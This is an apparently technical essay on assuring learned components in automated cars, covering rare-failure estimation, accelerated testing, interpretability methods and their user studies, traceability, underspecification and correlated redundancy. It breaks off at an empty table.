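Suppose two cars each fail ten times per million miles. The first has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles. Engineers drive each car for ten million miles, record about 100 failures per car and repair every kind they find. They almost certainly find all ten kinds in the first car, so its failure rate drops to nearly zero. The second car's failures are almost certainly all of different kinds, so the repairs remove about 100 of its 100,000 kinds, and its failure rate drops from 10 per million miles to about 9.99.

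The second car's failures have a heavy tail, which means that very rare kinds of failure make up much of the total. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the result a safety ceiling. Requiring a minimum score for every declared condition does not help, because nobody has declared the conditions in the tail.

In general, if kind i occurs λᵢ times per mile, the chance that it has not yet appeared after t miles is e^(−λᵢt). The rate that remains once engineers have repaired everything they have seen is therefore

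remaining rate = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢt)

The terms in this sum for frequent kinds soon shrink to almost nothing, while those for kinds with λᵢt far below 1 barely change. The formula also assumes that every repair works and causes no new failure, which is optimistic for a model that engineers repair by retraining.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Nobody can calculate the remaining rate directly, because the unseen kinds are unknown, but the kinds that have appeared exactly once provide a way to estimate it. The expected number of these after t miles is Σ λᵢt · e^(−λᵢt), which is t times the remaining rate. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by t therefore estimates how often new kinds will appear. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

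Suppose a team records 40 unusual encounters with pedestrians in 100,000 miles:

| Kind of encounter | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | 14 |
| Wheelchair user | 9 |
| Child on a scooter | 6 |
| Person carrying a ladder | 3 |
| Person in a full-body costume | 2 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Six of the 40 encounters were each the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. Per mile, the estimate is 6/100,000, or one new kind about every 17,000 miles. If 30 of the 40 had been the only one of their kind, the chance would be 75%, and the team would know that it had seen few of the rare kinds. For the second imaginary car, about 100 kinds were seen exactly once in ten million miles, so the estimate is 10 new kinds per million miles. One could correctly conclude from this rate that the repairs achieved almost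 nothing.

With only six kinds seen only once, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also depends on where the team draws the line between kinds. If wheelchair users by day and by night count separately, more kinds may have been seen only once, which would raise the estimate. The team also has to collect its encounters from ordinary driving, because a deliberate search for rare cases changes how often each kind turns up. And the estimate covers only how often a new kind of encounter will appear, not whether it will be harmless or one in which the car does not brake.

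### Making rare cases common

Accelerated testing deals with rarity by making dangerous situations frequent in a simulator and then correcting for the exaggeration. The correction is called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability f(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulator, each failure counts with the weight f(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in failure

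Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car hits her in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. The true collision rate is 2 per 100,000 encounters, so an ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 100 collisions. If testers make the pedestrian step out in half of all runs, 1,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. To correct for making the event more common, they give each collision a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 per 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the ordinary simulation's but takes a five-thousandth as many runs.

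*From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes how to use recorded traffic to test automated cars on rare events. Engineers keep only the events in which an automated car and a human driver could interact in a meaningful way, model the human driver's behaviour as random variables, and run simulations in which risky behaviour is more frequent. They then correct mathematically for that higher frequency to estimate the rates of crashes, injuries and near misses in everyday driving. In one test, a human-driven car cut in front of the automated one. One data set covered 213,309 miles driven by 108 volunteers, and another covered more than 25 million miles.

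A single cut-in can be described with a few numbers, such as the gap and the two speeds, but a whole drive contains thousands of moments at which any of the surrounding vehicles might do something. A run's weight is the product of the weights at all these moments, so a few runs can end up with enormous weights and dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) addresses this by training the surrounding traffic with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Almost all moments of a drive are harmless and contain no useful information about crashes, so Feng and colleagues deleted them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. The trained vehicles behave normally most of the time and make a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments. The probability of each such manoeuvre is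 known, so the weights can correct for it.

The team drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to deaths, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But because the other vehicles were simulated, the result is stronger evidence about how the car reacts to traffic than about whether its camera would recognise what is in front of it.

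### Do simulated cases only reflect what their designers imagined?

A simulator can test only the situations that someone put into it. If, in the van example, a person is lying on the road in 1 of every 50,000 encounters and the car always hits them, the true collision rate is 4 per 100,000. But if the simulator includes no one lying down, the estimate stays at 2 per 100,000, and adding more runs only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. SMIRK's simulator could have produced this error, because the team used only upright figures.

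Recorded traffic helps because engineers don't have to imagine events that cameras have already captured. But recordings miss rare events just as test drives do, so a simulator built on 25 million miles of driving lacks any event too rare to have occurred in those miles. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so the reconstructions can't include a mistake that only a learned component would make.

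Choosing the "critical" moments is harder to defend. Both accelerated methods save time by dropping moments that seem safe. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021), however, fatal accidents involving automated driving have begun in situations that people would not consider critical. If a detector fails to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, the moments before the crash look harmless to anyone who assumes that the car has detected it. A filter based on distances and speeds might keep the final second, but it could drop many of the moments in which the detector was already failing.

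Generating test scenarios by recombining known elements can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The search program that Bennaceur and colleagues used in 2026 did not target children specifically, but it showed that the detector had trouble with them. Someone still had to include a child in the simulator's catalogue. The search also favours scenes that end badly and applies no weights to correct for this, so the share of its scenes that end in a collision can't be converted into a collision rate on the road.

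Language models might expand the catalogue of rare cases, because they draw on far more descriptions of odd events than one team could write down. Zheng and colleagues propose having these models generate scenarios and tests in a structured language, subject to the same independent checks as the requirements the models draft. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't establish how many real rare cases the models would find. A checker can confirm that a generated scene is physically possible and within the declared domain, but it can't determine f(x), how often that scene occurs on the road. Without f(x), the scene can reveal a defect but can't help estimate the failure rate.

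The objection is therefore right about failure rates but only partly right about finding defects. Developers can use road data to estimate how much a simulator is missing. If the Good-Turing estimate for a fleet's unusual encounters is 15%, a simulator built from the same records probably lacks about 15% of the fleet's future unusual encounters, and developers should treat the simulator's failure rates as too low by an unknown amount.

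### Why an update weakens the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version as the claim. Results from an earlier version can sometimes support a new one, but this is probably infeasible for learned components because nobody can explain what the model does. With hand-written code, a reviewer may be able to show that a change to a car's navigation menu does not affect its brakes. Retraining a neural network, however, can change all of its parameters at once.

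Waymo says it pools the miles of all its releases because studies of earlier safety systems did the same and because smaller portions of data would have less statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but less so for judging the current release. If a release stayed in use for a month and covered 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over the same distance, so a clear rise in injury crashes would show up quickly. But they would have only 3.6 serious crashes and 0.2 deaths, so a release that doubled the risk of death would probably go unnoticed. Waymo relies on a separate approval process before each release to cover this risk.

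A change to a system can greatly increase the testing it needs, even if the change is probably an improvement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support its safety claim at 95% confidence. Engineers then release a second version that they are 80% sure is safer. The second version needs 170 million miles of its own to support the same claim, more than twice as many as the first.

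A rough calculation explains this seemingly paradoxical result. If engineers are 95% sure of the first version and 80% sure that the second is at least as safe, they can be about 76% sure of the second. That is lower than the 90% they started from with the first version. Raising confidence from 76% to 95% takes about 164 million miles by the earlier method, which is close to the published figure. If the engineers were 99% sure that the second version was at least as safe, enough driving by the first could make test miles for the second unnecessary.

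A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. Developers commonly reuse all their earlier evidence or discard it, and the paper proposes a weighted combination of old and new evidence instead. Developers must then justify the weight, and the first snow may matter more for a camera-based detector than a year of software changes.

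Developers can limit the risk while they gather new evidence. They can release a version in stages and expand its use only as safe operation accumulates, a method that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls confidence bootstrapping. They can also use shadow mode, in which the new component runs in the car and developers record its outputs, but it has no control. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting evidence for each driving situation in this way. Shadow mode suits a detector well because developers can directly compare the old and new versions' outputs for the same pedestrian. They can also replay every rare case on file. With an update, they lose evidence about the cases that are not on file, and only new driving can replace it.

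## Does interpretability make a component safer?

Tests can't cover cases that nobody has data for, so many engineers would like to examine how the model works. If a developer could see that a detector recognises people by their upright posture, they would expect it to miss someone lying on the road, even without any pictures of people lying down.

How useful interpretability is depends on who uses it. A developer searches for faults before release, an operator decides whether to accept a particular output, and an investigator reconstructs an accident. SMIRK's driver is hardly an operator in this sense, because SMIRK uses its detector less than four seconds before a collision, which leaves no time to study an explanation. The evidence about operators therefore comes mostly from medicine and factory inspection, where people have time to disagree with an output.

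### How the main methods work

Most explanations of image models are heat maps, which colour each region of an image by its influence on the output. One way to measure this influence is occlusion, which means covering a region and seeing how the output changes. Suppose a detector detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.90. Covering her legs lowers this to 0.60, and covering a road sign beside her lowers it to 0.88, so the legs have an influence of 0.30 and the sign 0.02.

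Gradient methods calculate the influence of every pixel at once. The gradient ∂S/∂x is the rate at which the score S changes as an input value x changes slightly. It misleads when the score has reached its ceiling. Take S = min(1, x) with x = 2. A small change in x leaves S at 1, so the gradient is 0, although S would be 0 without x. *Integrated gradients* avoid this by adding up the gradients on the way from a blank baseline x̄ to the real input:

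influence = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. Grad-CAM applies the gradient to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels and produces coarser maps. It was the most common method in a review of 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images, by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

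A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, the best-known example, hides random patches of an image, records the model's scores and fits a weighted sum to them. The fit can be misleading. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 if a person's head or legs are visible and 0.1 if neither is. A weighted sum fitted equally to the four combinations gives the head and the legs an influence of 0.4 each. SHAP, which averages each patch's contribution over every order of revealing the patches, also gives 0.4 each. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, gives 0 for both because the other patch keeps the score at 0.9. All these calculations are correct, but a developer who sees only one of them gets an incomplete picture.

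Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because people can read them. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, suggest asking whether a person could work out the model's outputs by hand in reasonable time. Using each of SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters only once would take a person 87 days at one multiplication per second.

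Other methods analyse a network's internal features. In TCAV, the developer chooses a concept, such as "stripes". The method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with stripes from images without them, and measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a given class. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict the concepts first and derive its answer from them.

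### Finding faults before release

Inspection has exposed faults that test scores had hidden. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions two well-known successes. In 2016, the explanation method LIME showed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them, although the researchers had chosen the pictures to produce that fault. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. Nobody had planted that shortcut, and the test score could not reveal it because the test pictures carried the same tag.

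Heat maps can also expose labeling errors. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that if a model's answer disagrees with the label, but the heat map highlights a region that looks sensible to a person, the label may be wrong. The developer can then correct the label instead of retraining the model to repeat the mistake.

However, a convincing heat map may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. The Guided Backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge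 detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. A developer could therefore be reassured by a neat outline of a pedestrian even if the network had learned nothing.

In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a region counts for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training answers and did no better than guessing on new images, yet some of their maps still traced the object plausibly.

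Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the model without being useful. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed that the results of one version depend on the data, so that version alone isn't enough to determine which method is better. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the approach on an image model designed to be interpretable, and the model's maps did change during the test.

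The 2022 study tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the developer does not suspect. The researchers added a hospital tag to all hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model on them. They counted a model as defective if adding the tag to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the tagged class. They repeated this with stripes and a blurred background instead of the tag, and with knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

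The heat maps generally highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. But they also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a map of the tag alone, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the defective dog classifier and 0.76 for the sound one. Maps of images without the tag could not show it. The methods had trouble detecting the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

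In the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then said whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
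| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and TCAV made people more hesitant about the defective model, but without a warning the median answer never fell below the middle of the scale. Only people who had received a warning and used TCAV tended to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure the methods and argues, more favourably, that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

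Once a developer suspects a shortcut, an ordinary test is often better than a heat map. If she thinks a detector relies on crosswalk stripes, she can compare its recall on images with and without them, which also measures how much damage the shortcut does. Unlike such a test, an explanation can suggest a fault nobody had thought of. This happened with the horse classifier, but the controlled tests give little reason to expect it to happen reliably.

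### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Operators need help because wrong advice can mislead even experts. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

An explanation should have two separate effects: people should accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones. An overall accuracy score can hide the second effect. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that measured both. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, and in the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone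 saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heat map. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 20 people per group, using logic questions from the US law school admission test and explanations written by a language model.

| Task | Correct outputs accepted: without explanation | With explanation | Wrong outputs corrected: without explanation | With explanation |
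|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 93.5% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 72.4% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Logic questions | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more correct outputs in all three tasks, but the radiologists corrected fewer of the wrong ones (50.8%, down from 57.7%). Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images with and without lesions) still rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. The published detection rates imply that the AI was wrong on only five images in each of the two inspection experiments, so the radiologists' drop amounts to about a third of an image per person. There is therefore little evidence that heat maps made the radiologists worse at catching errors, or that they made the factory workers better at it.

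Per 50 X-rays, radiologists with heat maps correctly accepted about 4.4 more AI outputs than those without, but failed to correct about 0.35 more AI errors. The heat maps would therefore do net harm only if an uncorrected AI error were more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly overruling the AI. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heat maps did not cause more missed lesions in this experiment.

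The results may differ between tasks because some explanations are easier to check than others. A worker can look at the highlighted spot on a circuit board and see whether a part is missing, and a reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the question. Explanations for abstract visual puzzles are harder to check, and Cohen and Feng's team found that they mainly increased confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Even on the logic questions, people who saw explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

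In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from a deliberately biased AI. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw explanations and 231 did not. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). When the AI also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), so the explanations did not prevent most of the harm.

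Ud Din and colleagues found few studies that examined this danger. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the wrong outputs. In both studies that found a benefit, the explanations were designed to prevent blind acceptance, by slowing the user down in one and presenting contrasting explanations in the other. Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because the median study had only ten clinicians.

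Some studies also credit explanations with gains that come from the AI's answer. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports that physicians' sensitivity in predicting disease control in lung cancer rose from 0.72 without AI to 0.87 with the AI and its explanations. This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's answer. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in the review, measured the two effects separately. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

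The effect also depends on the user. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. But in skin-disease experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. People who know little about a subject seem to follow an explanation whether or not it is right.

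Alternatively, the AI can give no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from wrong advice overall, but more missed diagnoses. SMIRK's anomaly detector has a similar trade-off between false detections and missed pedestrians.

### Explaining an accident afterwards

An investigator has an easier task than a developer in one respect, because she already knows which output was wrong. She may find it useful to look for a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a detector gave a woman in a dark coat a confidence of 0.30, below SMIRK's cut-off of 0.448. If the investigator lightens the coat in the stored image and the confidence rises to 0.60, she has shown that the coat's brightness affected this output. She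 can run this test only if the makers kept the original image and the exact version of the model.

Other changes might also have led to a detection, such as removing a shadow or moving the woman half a metre. Ward and Habli warn that quite different explanations can match a model equally well, that small changes to the input can alter an explanation, and that explanations don't capture causes. The counterfactual test is partly an exception, because the investigator changes the input and observes the result. But it doesn't explain why training produced a detector sensitive to dark coats. The investigator would have to examine the training data and the requirements to find that out. None of the experiments described here tested whether explanations help investigators reach the right conclusion.

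### Is measured performance enough?

The strongest reason to demand interpretability is that a rule applies to every input, while tests sample only a few. Suppose a developer reads in a decision tree that the model rejects any object wider than it is tall. She then knows that it will reject most people lying on the road, even if no test included one. Ward and Habli note more generally that an explanation of a whole model helps engineers reason about all its possible future outputs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that when a network's internal mechanisms are opaque, engineers can't fully apply safety arguments that rely on understanding each component.

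This argument is sound for models that people can read, but it doesn't apply to heat maps. A heat map explains one output for one input, so a developer who examines 1,000 of them has sampled 1,000 inputs, as a tester would. A global surrogate covers more inputs but only approximates the model, and the approximation may be worst in the rare cases that matter most. Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set without anyone understanding the network. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* therefore argues that verification is a more reliable way to make AI trustworthy than explanation.

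Opponents of requiring interpretability often compare learned components to medicines. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have measured their benefits and side effects. *From Algorithm to Bedside* applies the same approach to clinical AI. Its seven questions for judging a tool cover matters such as the patients studied, the outcomes and the consequences of errors, and none concerns how the model reaches its answer. Waymo's record supports this view, since the comparison with human drivers showed a large reduction in injuries without anyone having to interpret the software.

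The comparison with medicines has limits, because a medicine stays chemically the same after its trial, while developers can change every parameter of a model in an update. Trials also miss rare side effects, so regulators rely on doctors to notice and report them later. Doctors may be worse at noticing and reporting an AI's errors, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found experimentally that physicians have trouble learning from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Automatic logging can help where the true answer becomes known later, but a braking system that never detected a pedestrian may have nothing to log.

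Interpretability would help most when failures are too rare to measure before release. A hospital can measure within weeks that a diagnostic tool is wrong in one case in 50, and can decide whether that rate is acceptable without understanding the network. Understanding the model would be much more valuable to a carmaker whose car must cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, because it can't measure that rate before release. However, the methods available for large networks have not proved reliable at revealing unsuspected faults. An engineer can therefore reasonably want interpretability without accepting heat maps as a substitute for test miles that haven't been driven.

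### What an assurance argument can claim

Ward and Habli offer a pattern for including interpretability in an assurance argument. Its main claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support this claim, the makers have to show that they chose a suitable method that accurately reflects how the model works, that explanations reach the right people at the right time and place, and that those people can understand the format. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while the makers of an automated car may need one only after an incident. EASA's guidance similarly separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for people operating the aircraft.

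Their worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second derives a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can't follow how either network works, but they can compare the tissue map with the scan, and the two steps resemble their own way of working. The design also restricts shortcuts, because a mark in the corner of the scan can affect the diagnosis only if it changes the tissue map. But if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, a clinician can detect the error only by making her own diagnosis.

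Showing that people can understand a model does not show that it is safe. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes guidance that any interpretability requirement must have a clear link to a safety outcome. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that projects have different needs. One may have to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another can't tolerate any accident and needs to predict the model's behaviour.

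The makers of a pedestrian detector might claim that reviewers examined heat maps for 500 detections and found that the person had more influence than the background. If the heat-map method passes the randomisation tests, this evidence supports a narrow claim about those 500 detections. It cannot show how often the detector misses pedestrians, because these heat maps exist only where the detector found someone.

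The makers could strengthen the claim by testing the reviewers, much as the 2022 study did. They would train several copies of the detector, plant a different shortcut in some of them, and ask reviewers who don't know which copies are defective to find the faults. If the reviewers found nine of ten planted shortcuts and rejected few sound copies, their approval of the real detector would be evidence that it doesn't rely on shortcuts of the same kinds. For a product with an operator, the makers could run an equivalent test by including wrong outputs and counting how many the operator corrects with and without the explanation.

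## What is lost without a design specification, and can interpretability replace it?

For hand-written software, the design specification lists what the software should contain. A reviewer who searches a detector's heat maps for a shortcut has no equivalent document.

### What a specification does for hand-written code

SMIRK sends an image to its pedestrian detector when the time to collision falls below four seconds. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares the time with the limit. Tracing from requirements to code reveals functions that the programmers forgot, and tracing back reveals functions that nobody asked for. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, aircraft standards such as DO-178C, which covers software, assume that engineers can trace behaviour in this way.

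In a neural network, a reviewer can't trace a requirement to specific parameters or trace parameters back to a requirement. If she looks for "recognise children" among SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters, she finds no group of them that does only that. She also can't spot an unwanted function, such as the horse classifier's use of a photographer's tag, because the same parameters also carry out the intended functions.

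Testers of hand-written code can also measure how thoroughly they have exercised it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes two measures that safety standards use. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a car brakes only if an object is near, the detector reports a pedestrian and the anomaly detector accepts the image:

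| Test | Object near | Pedestrian reported | Image accepted | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Don't brake |

Test 1 alone can run every statement, but MC/DC requires all four tests. If the programmer had forgotten the anomaly check, the code would still pass test 1, but the car would brake in test 4, exposing the mistake. According to the survey, high coverage may not ensure correct behaviour, but it increases confidence in the results.

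Since a single image can exercise every unit of a network, researchers have proposed other measures based on how active the units are. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC, a leading measure of this kind, isn't a coverage criterion. NLC has no upper limit, so testers can't tell when they have finished. Surprise Adequacy, a related measure, had the same problem until researchers set limits and divided the range between them into buckets for the tests to fill. Testers can now reach 100%, but the buckets don't correspond to requirements, so filling them all doesn't show that anyone has tested the detector on children.

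A specification also helps engineers confine the effects of a change. If they lower SMIRK's limit from four seconds to three and a half, they can find every place where the code uses the limit and rerun the tests that depend on it. Kuwajima and colleagues describe learned components with the phrase "change anything, change everything". Retraining a detector to recognise one more kind of pedestrian may change all its parameters, and the team may then have to adapt the rest of the system to the new model.

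Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and both miss 50 of the same people. The detection rate stays at 99%, but the new version misses 50 people whom the old one detected. If the detector were hand-written code, an engineer could look for the cause in the lines that had changed, but with a learned detector she can only compare the two versions' results person by person.

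### Equal scores, different behaviour

A good test score doesn't determine which model a team will get. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on coarsely pixelated ones. Models for retinal photographs also diverged on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

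Many hand-written programs can also satisfy the same requirements, but a programmer chooses one solution and documents it, so a reviewer can question the choice. A trained network depends partly on the random seed, and nobody knows which alternatives training could have produced instead.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later compared individual predictions in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained four network designs on five kinds of medical image, making 50 copies of each design for each kind of image. The 50 copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

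An image counts toward the 50% if even one of the 50 copies gives a different output from the rest. The copies were "equally valid" only in the sense that a statistical test could not distinguish them. In one group, their accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, so there were probably too few test data to reveal real differences. The result still matters to a hospital, which has the same limited data and must choose one copy.

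The same study shows how an update can change individual results while barely changing the average. When the researchers replaced a small network with a larger one from the same family, average accuracy on X-rays fell only from 83.0% to 82.8%. But 5.2% of the images switched between those on which all copies agreed and those on which they did not.

The share of images on which a network can be proved robust can vary even more between training seeds than its accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to prove each one locally robust on 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. When the task was to recognise frost in pictures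 of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of images with a proof.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together, and because the 28.9 and 11.8 come from the disturbance sizes with the widest spread. For the other sizes on the Mars images, the standard deviation was about 5 to 6 points. A proof also remains valid for the network it describes, whatever the seed. But a team that retrains the network has to redo the proof and may not succeed.

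One obvious response is to train several copies and keep the best. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves. For the digits, the networks with the most proofs in one half also did best in the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a copy chosen for its results on 50 images might be mediocre on the next 50. Comparisons between products have the same problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

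### Two detectors with one blind spot

Safety engineers often install two different components for the same task, so that one works when the other fails. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a sound and widely used principle, but notes that its benefit depends on how strongly the failures are correlated. If each detector misses a share p of pedestrians and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

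P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and both detectors miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If ρ is 0.3, the result is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, the pair then misses 307 instead of 10, and the second detector misses about 31% of the people the first one misses.

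Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured much higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and varied whether the two networks shared their training data, their design and the way their starting values were set. Only the data made much difference. The last column below shows the results of the formula for their averages.

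| Images | Training data | Each network wrong | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 10.3% | 0.58 | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Shared | 27.8% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Photographs | Separate | 33.8% | 0.66 | 26% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors, but the networks were also less accurate, so the pairs did no better on letters and slightly worse on photographs. Low correlation is therefore not enough, and engineers need to measure how often both detectors fail. Showing the networks the same object from different directions, a crude substitute for using different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to treat the errors as independent.

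Gottschalk and colleagues varied the design only by adding a layer. Larger differences can help, as Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found when they compared seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They calculated how often at least one detector in a pair was right about an object, and how often both were. These two figures are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation, assuming that both detectors in a pair have the same error rate:

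| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
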